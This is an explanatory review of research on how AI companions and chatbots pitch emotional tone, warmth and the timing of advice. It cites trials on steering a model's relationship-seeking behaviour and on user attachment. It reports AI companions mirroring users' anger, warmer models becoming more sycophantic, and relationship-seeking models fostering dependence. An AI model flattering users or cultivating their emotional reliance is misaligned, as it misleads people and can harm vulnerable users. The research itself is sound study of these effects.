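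Participants chose deep replies especially often for good news, such as a promotion, a dream job or a new flat. They more often chose moderate replies for regret over past mistakes, and leaned towards moderate or non-emotional ones after the end of a three-year relationship. For bereavement they chose both deep and moderate replies, and for work–life imbalance their choices were spread across all three styles. Overall, the situation influenced what people chose (p = .002), but no two situations differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons, so designers shouldn't use this list to assign each situation a fixed style.

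Moderate and deep replies had almost the same average rating, 7.98 and 7.96, while non-emotional replies averaged 4.96. Ratings of the deep replies varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.18 against 1.32 for the moderate ones. A moderate tone is therefore the safer default for a stranger, as Huang and colleagues recommend. They found no reliable difference between men and women, so the results don't support choosing a tone by gender. These ratings come from mostly young volunteers judging single replies to other people's troubles, and someone who is actually grieving might choose differently.

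People in the same situation can also want different kinds of support. *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (Jung, 2026) surveyed 38 online students about the support they would like from a chatbot. An "encouraging coach" appealed to 37%, a "calm mentor" to 32% and a "direct problem solver" to 26%. In interviews, one student said that "being extra empathetic would feel fake", while another wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the stress before offering any help.

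Culture may also affect how people respond to a chatbot's tone, including its use of emojis. For *AI chatbots in mental Health* (2026), Lee, Yang and colleagues showed 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people conversations between ChatGPT and someone with a mental health concern. According to Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, emojis lowered the Americans' ratings of the information. When the person in the conversation was sharing painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service themselves. The Chinese participants' ratings didn't change, but they were already close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a small effect. The researchers had also translated the Chinese replies from English, so the study didn't test a tone written for Chinese readers.

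### Copying the user's emotion

A system that tries to fit its tone to someone's mood can end up copying the mood. Affect mirroring means answering an emotion with the same emotion, such as anger with anger. People do this with each other partly automatically, and it helps them feel connected.

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, measured how far AI companions do this. They gathered screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 in Reddit forums about companions, and kept 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed at least one strong emotion. A classifier then scored every message for eight emotions, including anger, sadness, love and optimism.

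For all eight emotions, companions matched the user's emotion more often than chance would predict, but the association was weak. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association between the user's main emotion and the companion's was 0.18, rising to 0.23 after a strongly emotional message. After such a message, the companion also expressed that emotion more than it usually did in the same conversation. Over whole conversations, companions expressed about as much sadness as their users, but more love and optimism and less anger and disgust. Sad messages also tended to draw extra optimism, which looks more like consoling the user than copying their emotion.

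Mirroring comforts people because it shows that they were understood, but it can also deepen their anger. Suppose the job seeker writes, "They strung me along for six weeks." A mirroring companion might answer, "Six weeks! That's outrageous. They treated you like dirt." The job seeker now knows that the companion understood, but also has a new accusation to be angry about. If the next message is angrier, the companion will match that too. Despair can build in the same way, because "nothing ever works out for me" seems more true when someone else is gloomy about it too. Psychologists have studied a human version called co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly discuss their troubles and become both closer and more distressed.

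Burleson's scale suggests that a listener can instead name and explain a feeling without acting it out. For example, "Six weeks is a long wait for a no, and it makes sense that you're angry" acknowledges the anger calmly.

Chu and colleagues call the risky pattern "emotional sycophancy", the emotional counterpart of telling people what they want to hear. They measured how companions replied, not how users felt afterwards, so they are inferring the harm. People also tend to post unusual conversations, and many of those studied were role-play, where a furious reply may just be in character.

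### When sympathy replaces the answer

Suppose someone has just lost their job and is frightened. They have two months of savings and ask what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and tells them to file for unemployment benefits today, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance before cancelling it. A bad reply tells them to take time to process the news and lean on friends, but gives no practical steps. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this *goal displacement*, where warmth and reassurance replace the help the person asked for.

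To detect displacement, raters use a deletion test in which they mentally strike out every purely supportive sentence. If a complete answer remains, the warmth did no damage. If the remainder is noticeably thin, or almost nothing, the reply counts as displaced.

Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios in fields such as medicine, money, careers and parenting. In 130 of them, a hard fact makes the obvious answer wrong, such as a cutoff that makes the person ineligible for a scheme, and half of these also express distress. In another 35, the person wants only comfort, so the failure to look for is unrequested problem-solving. The last 65 contain neither a hard fact nor distress and serve as a check. Eighteen models answered each scenario once, without a system prompt, and the two researchers scored 4,134 replies without knowing which model had written them. Outside raters scored a sample of 191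 replies and agreed closely with the researchers.

The models' results varied enormously, as this selection shows.

| Model | Sympathy displaced help (130 scenarios) | Problem-solving displaced comfort (35 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
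| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

Empty sympathy has almost disappeared from the newer large models in the test. It remains common in small models with downloadable weights, where the pooled rate was 23.6%. A company might well choose one of these models for a companion app because they are cheap to run.

Unwanted problem-solving has been more persistent. Seven leading models offered it in 8.2% of the comfort scenarios, and among the downloadable models, larger ones did only slightly better than small ones (25.7% against 31.7%). With 35 scenarios, each bad reply adds almost three percentage points to a model's rate, so small differences between models mean little. But *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found a similar tendency. In its simulated support conversations, 58.9% of the model's turns contained advice, and the share hardly changed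 with the person's distress.

An auditor who tests only for sycophancy may miss displacement. Ariel and Laban had raters check 80 replies for both, and found 28 sycophantic replies and 6 displaced ones, with only 3 that were both. A reply can be sycophantic without being displaced, for example if it flatters someone's plan but still lists every step they need.

Preference training, which can teach a model to flatter, seems to reduce displacement. On scenarios that combined distress with a hard fact, the open model OLMo-2 displaced 52.3% of the time after learning from sample conversations, and 13.8% after further training on preferences. This is a single small model, but the result suggests that raters notice when a question goes unanswered.

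The benchmark scores only the first reply, which is awkward for studying pacing. A model that comforts someone briefly and saves the practical steps for its next message would count as displaced. That is fair when rent is due and the person asked what to do first, but it would be harsh for the late-night message, which asked for nothing.

### Infer, ask or offer a setting

A system can learn what tone someone wants by inferring it from their messages, asking them, or letting them choose one in the settings.

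Inferring what users want takes no effort from them, and general assistants do it by default. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state what they assumed about the people writing to them. For questions about personal dilemmas and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". People don't want validation from AI as often as the models assume. Participants judged the main aim of questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance. They chose emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time when the question was for another person, but 58% when it was for an AI. For posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. The comparison is imperfect because one group judged what a stranger wanted while the other imagined asking the question themselves. Still, a model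 that learned from human conversation may offer comfort that people would expect only from a friend.

This seems to contradict Ariel and Laban, whose models offered solutions to people who wanted comfort. Both findings could be true if models respond to the surface of a message, reassuring people who use emotional words in a question and offering solutions to people who mention a problem in a complaint.

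Better emotion detection probably wouldn't fix this. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion for two weeks and compared its estimates of their emotions with their own reports across 1,093 sessions. The companion was better at estimating how pleasant or unpleasant people felt than how agitated they were, but the size of its errors had little to do with whether they felt understood. They felt understood when it explored their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings. The support they wanted also changed over time, so even a correct guess could go out of date. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing users what the model has assumed about them and letting them override it.

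Asking people what they want avoids guesswork. The question can be as simple as whether they would rather keep talking or get practical help. But it can become routine. Someone in tears who has to choose an option before getting a kind word may feel that they are filling in a form, and some people don't know what they want until they have talked for a while. It helps to acknowledge the feeling first and to ask only when the answer would change the reply.

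A setting gives people the most control, but it becomes outdated as their preferences change. In Huang and colleagues' study, 23 of the 51 participants changed their preferred style in less than an hour. Fourteen moved towards deeper emotion, and nine moved from deep to moderate, often because the deep replies had started to seem exaggerated or artificial.

A setting can also have effects that its name doesn't make clear. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 posts in its default manner, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But the friend agreed more with the writer's version of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing it, while the therapist did the opposite. Ordinary readers rated the two about equally helpful. A user who picks "friend" for the warmth will also get more agreement, probably without noticing.

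Jung tested the three approaches in a slightly different form, showing 25 online students mock-ups of a study chatbot. In one, students set the tone themselves. In another, the system inferred it. In the third, a mixture of the two, the system proposed a change of tone and the student accepted or refused. Students said that adjusting the tone by hand interrupted their studying, that the automatic version was unpredictable, and that the mixture risked cluttering the screen. Eleven preferred the mixture, eight the automatic version and six the manual one, which is too close to name a winner. When Jung built a tidier version of the mixture, 88% of 25 students preferred it to a chatbot that never adapted. This suggests that the idea appeals to students, but they had only watched a video and clicked through scripted demonstrations, so the study doesn't show whether it helps anyone who is upset.

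A setting works for lasting preferences, such as short replies or no emojis. A companion can infer what the person wants when the message leaves little doubt, as with "I just need to vent" or a direct question about a deadline. Asking helps when the message is less clear. For the late-night message, a companion could write, "That stings, especially when you'd let yourself hope. We can talk about it, look at what's next, or leave it for tonight." This reply offers some comfort right away, and the person can easily say if they wanted something else.

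## Setting how warm the system is

A companion that adapts its tone to each message still has a general level of warmth, which shows in how often it talks about itself, how personally invested it sounds and how much it acts like a friend. Someone chooses that level, even if only by leaving the model as it was trained. Some large providers now let users choose between a friendly and a businesslike personality. To choose well, a developer needs to know how a small increase in warmth affects people over weeks of use.

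The fullest evidence comes from the British trial that Kirk and colleagues ran after their survey of AI use. They adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how strongly it invited a bond. This let them set warmth in equal steps.

### A dial inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running. A well-chosen vector changes one aspect of the model's replies and leaves the others much the same.

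Before adding the vector, the researchers multiply it by a number called λ (lambda):

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The model is unchanged at λ = 0, more relationship-seeking at positive values, and less so at negative values. At λ = −1, the late-night message about the job might get the reply "Many qualified applicants are rejected. Would you like to review your application?" At λ = +1, the reply might be "My heart sank when I read that. I've been rooting for you all week."

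To find the vector, the team had three language models write conversations in which the same message got both a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. The team then used about 16,000 examples to train a vector that made Llama more likely to write the first kind of reply when added and the second kind when subtracted. They trained 32 candidates and chose one for layer 31, which strongly affected the model's manner with little loss of coherence.

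A written instruction such as "be warm" would have been easier but gives less control. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, one unit of λ moved the steered Llama's replies by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a prompt moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Users can also override written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, such as acting more like a tool, the prompted models shifted by about four points and the steered one by less than a quarter of a point. That stability keeps participants in an experiment from undoing their own treatment, but it would be a fault in a product, where people should be able to ask for less warmth and get it.

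*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) finds that the effects of steering vary from one input to another and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore first tested their vector on 297 people, and settled on λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In that range, the model's scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of the original scores.

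Sycophancy was an exception, rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, so people who got a warmer model also got a more sycophantic one. *The geometry of yes* describes a similar link, where suppressing a model's positive emotions reduces sycophancy but makes the model harsher. Some of the effects the trial attributes to relationship-seeking may therefore come from sycophancy.

### Four weeks of weekday conversations

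The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 adults they had surveyed to the five versions of Llama, about 400 to each. From Monday to Friday for four weeks in the spring of 2025, participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes a day. Every Friday, they answered questions about how attached they felt to it.

The study also randomised two other factors. Half the participants discussed their own lives, choosing from topics such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated British policies with a model that argued for them. Separately, half used a model that had summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest used one that started afresh every day. In all, 1,820 people reached the final session. Dropout didn't differ between the groups, so people abandoning the colder models can't explain the results.

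A companion study gave another 1,506 people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes with one of the same five versions. About five weeks later, 86.5% of them returned for a follow-up survey. Comparing the two studies gives some idea of what repeated contact adds, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Most reported results compare the two relationship-seeking versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). Points in this table are on 0–100 scales, and health is in standard deviations (SD).

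| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference |
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
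| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD, not reliable |

The largest effect was on whether people saw the AI as a tool or a friend. Participants on average still saw it as closer to a tool, but relationship-seeking moved them considerably towards "friend", mostly within the first week. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were also about five points more inclined to think that AI systems in general really are conscious or have feelings. A single session had no reliable effect on this belief.

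Participants noticed when the model had memory, but memory had mostly null effects, perhaps because people can mistake warmth for memory. Among participants whose model had no memory, those given a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

### Liking and wanting

People usually want what they enjoy, but not always. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge based a theory of addiction on this distinction between wanting and liking. They proposed that repeated drug use can make someone crave a drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of the same pattern. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking people each week how far they agreed with "I feel sad that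 my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

At the start, the relationship-seeking models led by 11 points on engagement. By the end, the lead was 4 points. Their appeal had worn off while people had warmed to the relationship-avoiding models. The lift in mood after a conversation faded as well, by 0.12 points a session, which adds up to most of the original 2.5-point advantage over 20 sessions. (Mood after conversations with the colder models also slipped, though not reliably.)

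Separation distress, by contrast, grew over the month among people with relationship-seeking models, even though they felt less understood as time went on. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, and talking about emotional topics rather than politics increased that interest by a further 7.5 points. A single session with a relationship-seeking model made no reliable difference a month later.

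Because people can be poor judges of their own attachment, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session.

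This test doesn't support a simple link between warmth and attachment. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking model but also fairly common with the coldest one, and overall the warm and cold groups didn't differ reliably. Some people who said goodbye to the coldest model may have been polite or curious. Afterwards, 15.8% of them felt more negative about the AI, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

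A month of relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness or social connection, which makes the growing attachment more worrying than if people kept wanting the conversations because they benefited from them. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction, so the trial was large enough to detect an ordinary benefit.

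The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who spent the month discussing their feelings had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who argued about policy, by 0.06 SD. Compared with the single-session group, though, the emotional talkers were no worse off and the political talkers were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, because they took up time that could have been better spent. That reading depends on the non-randomised comparison between the two studies, but it fits a later experiment. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

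### The setting people like best

Having five versions, from λ = −1 to λ = +1, let the researchers draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the dose (here, warmth) increases. Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all rose to a peak near λ = 0.5 and then fell, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment.

The strongest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that gushes and claims to have lived through things may go past what people will accept from a machine. The calibration study makes it less likely that people were just reacting to garbled replies. The exact peak is uncertain because the trial tested no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

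To see where real products fell on this curve, the team scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was at about λ = 0.28, a little warmer than unsteered Llama and some way short of the peak. Relationship-seeking had been rising by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale. At the vector's slope of 2.39 points per unit of λ, moving from 0.28 to 0.5 adds about half a point, or roughly seven months of growth at that rate. The conversion is rough because different AI judges produced the two sets of scores. The trend also may not have continued, because companies have since written rules against encouraging emotional reliance. The 2025 median therefore doesn't show how warm the models of late 2026 are.

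The shape of the curve is a problem for teams that tune warmth by user preference. Suppose a coaching company tries five levels of warmth for a week each and keeps the one with the best ratings. It will probably choose something near λ = 0.5, which is also the most attaching setting, without having looked at attachment. Preference training can have the same result, since raters judge relationship-seeking replies at first sight, when their appeal is greatest. In this trial the gushing extreme was less attaching than the moderate version, so a team worried about clinginess may be wrongly reassured by having avoided the extreme.

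This complicates the advice of Huang and colleagues, who recommended moderate emotion as the default for a stranger. Their moderate replies only added brief sympathy to an answer, whereas λ = 0.5 changes a whole set of behaviours. The two findings are compatible, because a companion can say "I'm sorry, that's rough" without presenting itself as a friend. But a setting isn't safe just because it is called "moderate", and a designer has to ask which behaviours it includes.

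### Working out the number needed to harm

Averages don't show how many people develop the worrying pattern. To estimate this, Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress, and sorted people by the direction of each.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% (engaged) | 13.8% (satisfied without becoming attached) |
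| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (the "dependency" profile) | 18.1% (losing interest) |

The dependency profile was more common among people with relationship-seeking models. Epidemiologists express such differences as a *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

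For relationship-seeking alone, the published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people with the warmer models fitted the profile, against 21% with the colder ones. That difference of about 4.3 percentage points gives a number needed to harm of about 23, meaning one more person fitted the profile for every 23 who had a warmer model instead of a colder one. Emotional topics, compared with political ones, also gave 23. The combination of a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics is the closest to how people use a companion app. About 27% of people with both fitted the profile, against about 18% of people with neither, so the number needed to harm fell to 11.

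Among a million users, these figures would mean about 43,000 extra people with the profile from relationship-seeking alone (1,000,000 ÷ 23) and about 91,000 from the combination (1,000,000 ÷ 11). Small changes in tone could therefore affect many people in a widely used product.

Both estimates are imprecise. With roughly 800 people in each group, the first comparison could mean anything from almost no extra cases to nearly 90,000 per million. The second more clearly shows an increase, of very roughly 30,000 to 150,000 per million. Both estimates count extra cases compared with a million people using a colder AI, not a million people using no AI.

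"Harm" is also a strong word for fitting this profile, which is better understood as an early warning. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness on Fridays rose slightly, even though that person might be perfectly well. The researchers also checked how the results changed with the size of the trends.

### Disputes about dependence

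Kirk and colleagues point out two differences between their trial's results and addiction. A larger dose usually makes addiction worse, but their strongest dose put people off. People with severe addiction also carry on despite serious harm, which Kirk and colleagues didn't find in the trial. Some descriptions of the trial go further than its data. For example, Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the AI Security Institute, presents the results as "addiction-like patterns".

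Clinical definitions are stricter still. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Strictly defined, attachment has four parts: wanting to be near someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffering when separated. The trial's main measure of wanting covers only the last of these. Problematic use means losing control, letting the habit crowd out other things or persisting despite harm, and feeling sad on a Friday is none of these.

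Researchers across the field have trouble measuring emotional dependence on AI. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, they either adapt questionnaires about social media and smartphones or write their own, and these may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes studies that count discomfort at losing access to AI as a sign of an emotional bond, though a programmer might feel the same about losing a search engine. Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this confusion by measuring separation distress and reliance on the AI's advice separately, and by following the same people over time.

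The study's measure of wanting has a more basic weakness. Participants earned £12 an hour and got bonuses for completing each week, so their return shows little about whether they wanted to come back. The weekly tasks also included a discussion with the AI about whether to continue with the study. Outside a trial, the most obvious sign of wanting is that someone opens the app unprompted, which this design couldn't observe.

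The closest comparable experiment is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), the type of conversation and the choice of text or voice influenced emotional dependence, and people who initially trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive became more dependent. The trial didn't vary relationship-seeking in steps, so it can't confirm the peak near λ = 0.5, but it suggests that an average curve could hide large differences between people.

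The study has other limits, and the true effects could differ from its results in either direction. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models even in 2025, and a more capable model might make the same warmth more convincing or more useful. Sessions lasted ten minutes at most, while some people talk to companions for hours. The sample represented the general population rather than the lonely or distressed people who are more likely to seek out a companion. Kirk and colleagues note reports of mental health crises among users and warn that the risks for vulnerable people may be worse than those they measured.

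### Choosing a level

For a general assistant or coaching product, the trial gives little reason to add relationship-seeking behaviour. People found it pleasant at first, but the enjoyment didn't last, and the behaviour made the model no more helpful and left them no healthier. A company might argue that enjoyment is worth something, as it is in a game, and justifies a modest amount of attachment, but that argument is weaker when the enjoyment is short-lived.

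A setting around the unsteered model (λ = 0) or slightly colder looks like a reasonable place to start, though the main comparisons left out λ = 0 and the trial can't identify the best setting. Making a product as cold as possible isn't a good alternative, given how some people felt after saying goodbye to the coldest model.

It may be possible to keep the kindness and drop the rest. The steering vector changed sensitivity, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and human-likeness all together, so nobody can tell from the trial which of them produced the attachment. Most of the damage may have come from lines like "I've been rooting for you all week", and none from accurately acknowledging someone's embarrassment. The obvious next experiment would give one group a model that acknowledges feelings but claims none of its own, and another group a model that does both. Until then, dropping the claimed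 feelings is probably the better choice, since they are also hard to defend as honest.

A product team can copy part of the trial without access to a model's activations. It can write two or three versions of its system prompt, assign consenting users to them at random, and ask the same questions every week for at least a month. The trial's first-week ratings alone would have favoured the relationship-seeking models by 11 points. The team should check whether enjoyment lasts, and whether the people who enjoy the product less are the ones who find it harder to leave.

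## Choosing when to listen, advise or wait

A companion can have the right tone and a sensible level of warmth and still give advice one message too soon. Emotional bypassing and pushiness are mostly errors of timing. "Ask them for feedback" is good advice for someone who didn't get a job, but a minute after the rejection email it sounds like changing the subject. The next morning it may be just what they want to hear. A system often doesn't yet have the information it needs to choose the moment, so good pacing depends heavily on getting that information.

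### What therapists ask and chatbots tell

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two sets of messages from fictional clients for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, published in JMIR Mental Health. One client is caught between his girlfriend and his family. The other describes depression and social anxiety, and later has suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied to both in text. The chatbots, in the versions current on 1 May 2024, were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, the companions Replika and Pi, and the character apps Character.ai and Chai. Two raters then labelled the techniques in every reply.

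| Technique | Average uses by therapists | Average uses by chatbots | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for concrete detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | .001 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | .003 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 | .02 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 | .02 |
| Affirming something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 | .045 |
| Naming the client's emotion | 1.4 | 1.4 | .78 |

The chatbots also wrote far more, averaging 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. That may explain some of the extra advice and reassurance. It can't explain why the chatbots asked for detail half as often, since longer replies have more room for questions too.

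The therapists who read the transcripts of ChatGPT, Pi and Replika complained mainly that the chatbots advised people they knew almost nothing about. One pointed out that the client could have met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another said that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so a client told to reason with his parents might conclude that the adviser didn't understand and stop talking. The same therapist compared the directive replies to those of a trainee who is eager to help. The chatbots named emotions as often as the therapists did, so a test that checked only for this would have missed the problem.

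Therapists said that when someone may be in danger, they become blunt, asking about plans and means and telling the person to go to an emergency department. The chatbots had been directive about relationships but became tentative about suicide. Replika, for example, encouraged the client not to hesitate to contact a hotline. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number, and two of those did so two messages after the client had mentioned suicidal thoughts. A rule such as "listen first, advise later" therefore needs an exception for danger, when the system should give clear instructions immediately.

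The client's messages were scripted and stayed the same whatever anyone replied, so the therapists' questions never got answers, and the study couldn't test whether asking them led to better advice. The therapists also judged the chatbots as therapy, but someone who asks ChatGPT for ideas about a family row may only want ideas.

### What newer models do

All seven chatbots are now several generations old, and newer studies have mixed results. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) bases its title's claim on a test in which four models, including GPT-4.1, supported simulated people in distress. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), experts asked about models' attempts to mend a strained conversation most often complained that the models moved too quickly to solutions.

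But *Move by Move* (2026), which labels each step that models take when they conduct psychotherapy, describes a tendency to ask questions. In one example, 16 of 18 model replies to an anxious client only asked a question. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model's habits depend on the role it is given. The same model might advise too early as an assistant and ask questions for too long as a therapist.

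Tests with simulated clients may also make models look better paced than they are. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients revealed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way, while people playing clients took longer to work out what the problem was. Advice in the third message may be reasonable if the client has explained everything in the first two. The simulated clients ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly small model, so newer ones may be more realistic.

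The most useful measurement, from *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), counts late advice as well as early advice. The paper examined how an AI assistant supported people over time after a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. On average, about 21% of the assistant's recommendations were premature. The rate fell by three to six percentage points when users brought up the crisis themselves.

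In follow-ups, the assistant gave premature advice most often to people whose recovery had stalled (18%), compared with 10% for those who were recovering and 8% for those who were ambivalent. This fits the righting reflex, since someone who is stuck gives a helper the most to fix. Yet the share of well-timed replies was almost the same in all three groups (79–80%), because the groups that received less premature advice received more late advice. An auditor who measured only premature advice would have wrongly concluded that the assistant's timing was better with those groups, and a developer who trained only against premature advice might get a system that waits too long.

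### A narrower range of moves

Good timing also requires having responses other than advice. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, compares the range of strategies that people and models use. Both people and models write the supporter's next message in 300 unfinished support conversations. A classifier then labels each message with any of 15 strategies, such as asking for clarification, reframing a negative thought, planning together or offering hope.

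People spread their replies more evenly across the strategies than the models did. The gap between their most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points, compared with 71 for Llama models, 76 for Gemini and about 80 for both GPT and Claude. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement.

When human raters compared a person's reply with a model's without knowing which was which, they still preferred the model's more often, in 46.8% of cases against 35.8% for the person's, and called the rest ties. Both people and models had been told to write one to three sentences, so length doesn't explain the preference. The benchmark's explanation is that models are reliably polite, fluent and steady, while people are sometimes blunt or hesitant. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) also describes AI replies as popular but formulaic.

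Both findings call for some caution. The models were instructed to acknowledge the person's feelings, which would narrow anyone's range of responses. Hippocratic AI, which makes voice agents for healthcare, also co-authored the benchmark, and its model ranked second overall.

The raters saw only one new message per conversation, which matters more for pacing because a warm acknowledgment can be the best next message in many different conversations and still be a poor choice the fourth time in the same one. Models had less of an advantage in 20 conversations rewritten to make the person angry or resistant. The leading models, which had beaten the average human responder in ordinary conversations, only matched them in these. Human responders more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere.

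### Why pressure provokes resistance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is taking away a choice try to get it back, often by defending the option they are being steered away from. He called this *reactance*. It explains why a person who was half planning to call someone may start giving reasons not to when told, "You really should call them tomorrow."

In 1985, Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch tested how pressure from therapists affected parents in training. The therapists alternated between their usual manner and phases in which they deliberately taught and confronted more. Parents resisted more during those phases and less when the therapists stopped, so the resistance came partly from the therapists' behavior, not only from the clients. Chatbot users can leave more easily than clients in a room, so they may resist by typing a polite "ok thanks"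 and closing the app.

The alternative recommended in self-determination theory, which includes the three psychological needs described earlier, is *autonomy support*. This means acknowledging how the person sees things, giving reasons for suggestions, offering real choices and avoiding controlling language. A coaching app could replace the controlling "You must send two applications tonight" with "You'd planned two applications this week. Do you want to keep that, change it or drop it?" The second version reminds the person of their own goal and leaves the decision with them.

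Asking permission is the simplest way to support someone's autonomy. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor finds out what the person already knows, asks whether they would like a suggestion, offers it, and asks what they think of it. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) describes someone who says that even yoga, which they used to love, has become a chore, and a supporter who urges them to push themselves to do it. In the suggested alternative, the supporter acknowledges how discouraging that must be, says they have some ideas, and asks whether the person wants to hear them or would rather the supporter just listen for now.

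Asking permission to give advice only works if the person can say no. A companion that hears "not now" and gives its advice anyway makes things worse than if it had never asked. The request also shouldn't contain the advice, as in "Can I tell you why you should ring your manager?" Someone who writes "What should I say in the email?" has already asked for advice, so asking their permission wastes their time.

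Accepting advice doesn't prove that it was welcome or good. Amat-Lefort and colleagues describe a large trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on decisions that were hard to reverse. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their well-being. A product team that counts accepted suggestions would have considered this a success.

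### What students did with a coach for a week

In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to a coach's suggestions when no researcher is present. Despite the title, the coach was a text chatbot. It had instructions to ask open questions, help students set goals and suggest practical strategies, and it remembered earlier conversations. Thirty-eight university students used it for a week, exchanging 4,352 messages with it.

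The researchers labelled what the students did in each message. In about 21% of messages, students took the initiative, for example by deciding on a next step, and in about 10% they stated a preference or set a boundary. All but one student did each of these at least once. Students reshaped or rejected a suggestion in 5.8% of messages and simply accepted one in 4.9%. One student wrote that finishing assignments by 9 p.m. was unrealistic: "It gives me pressure."

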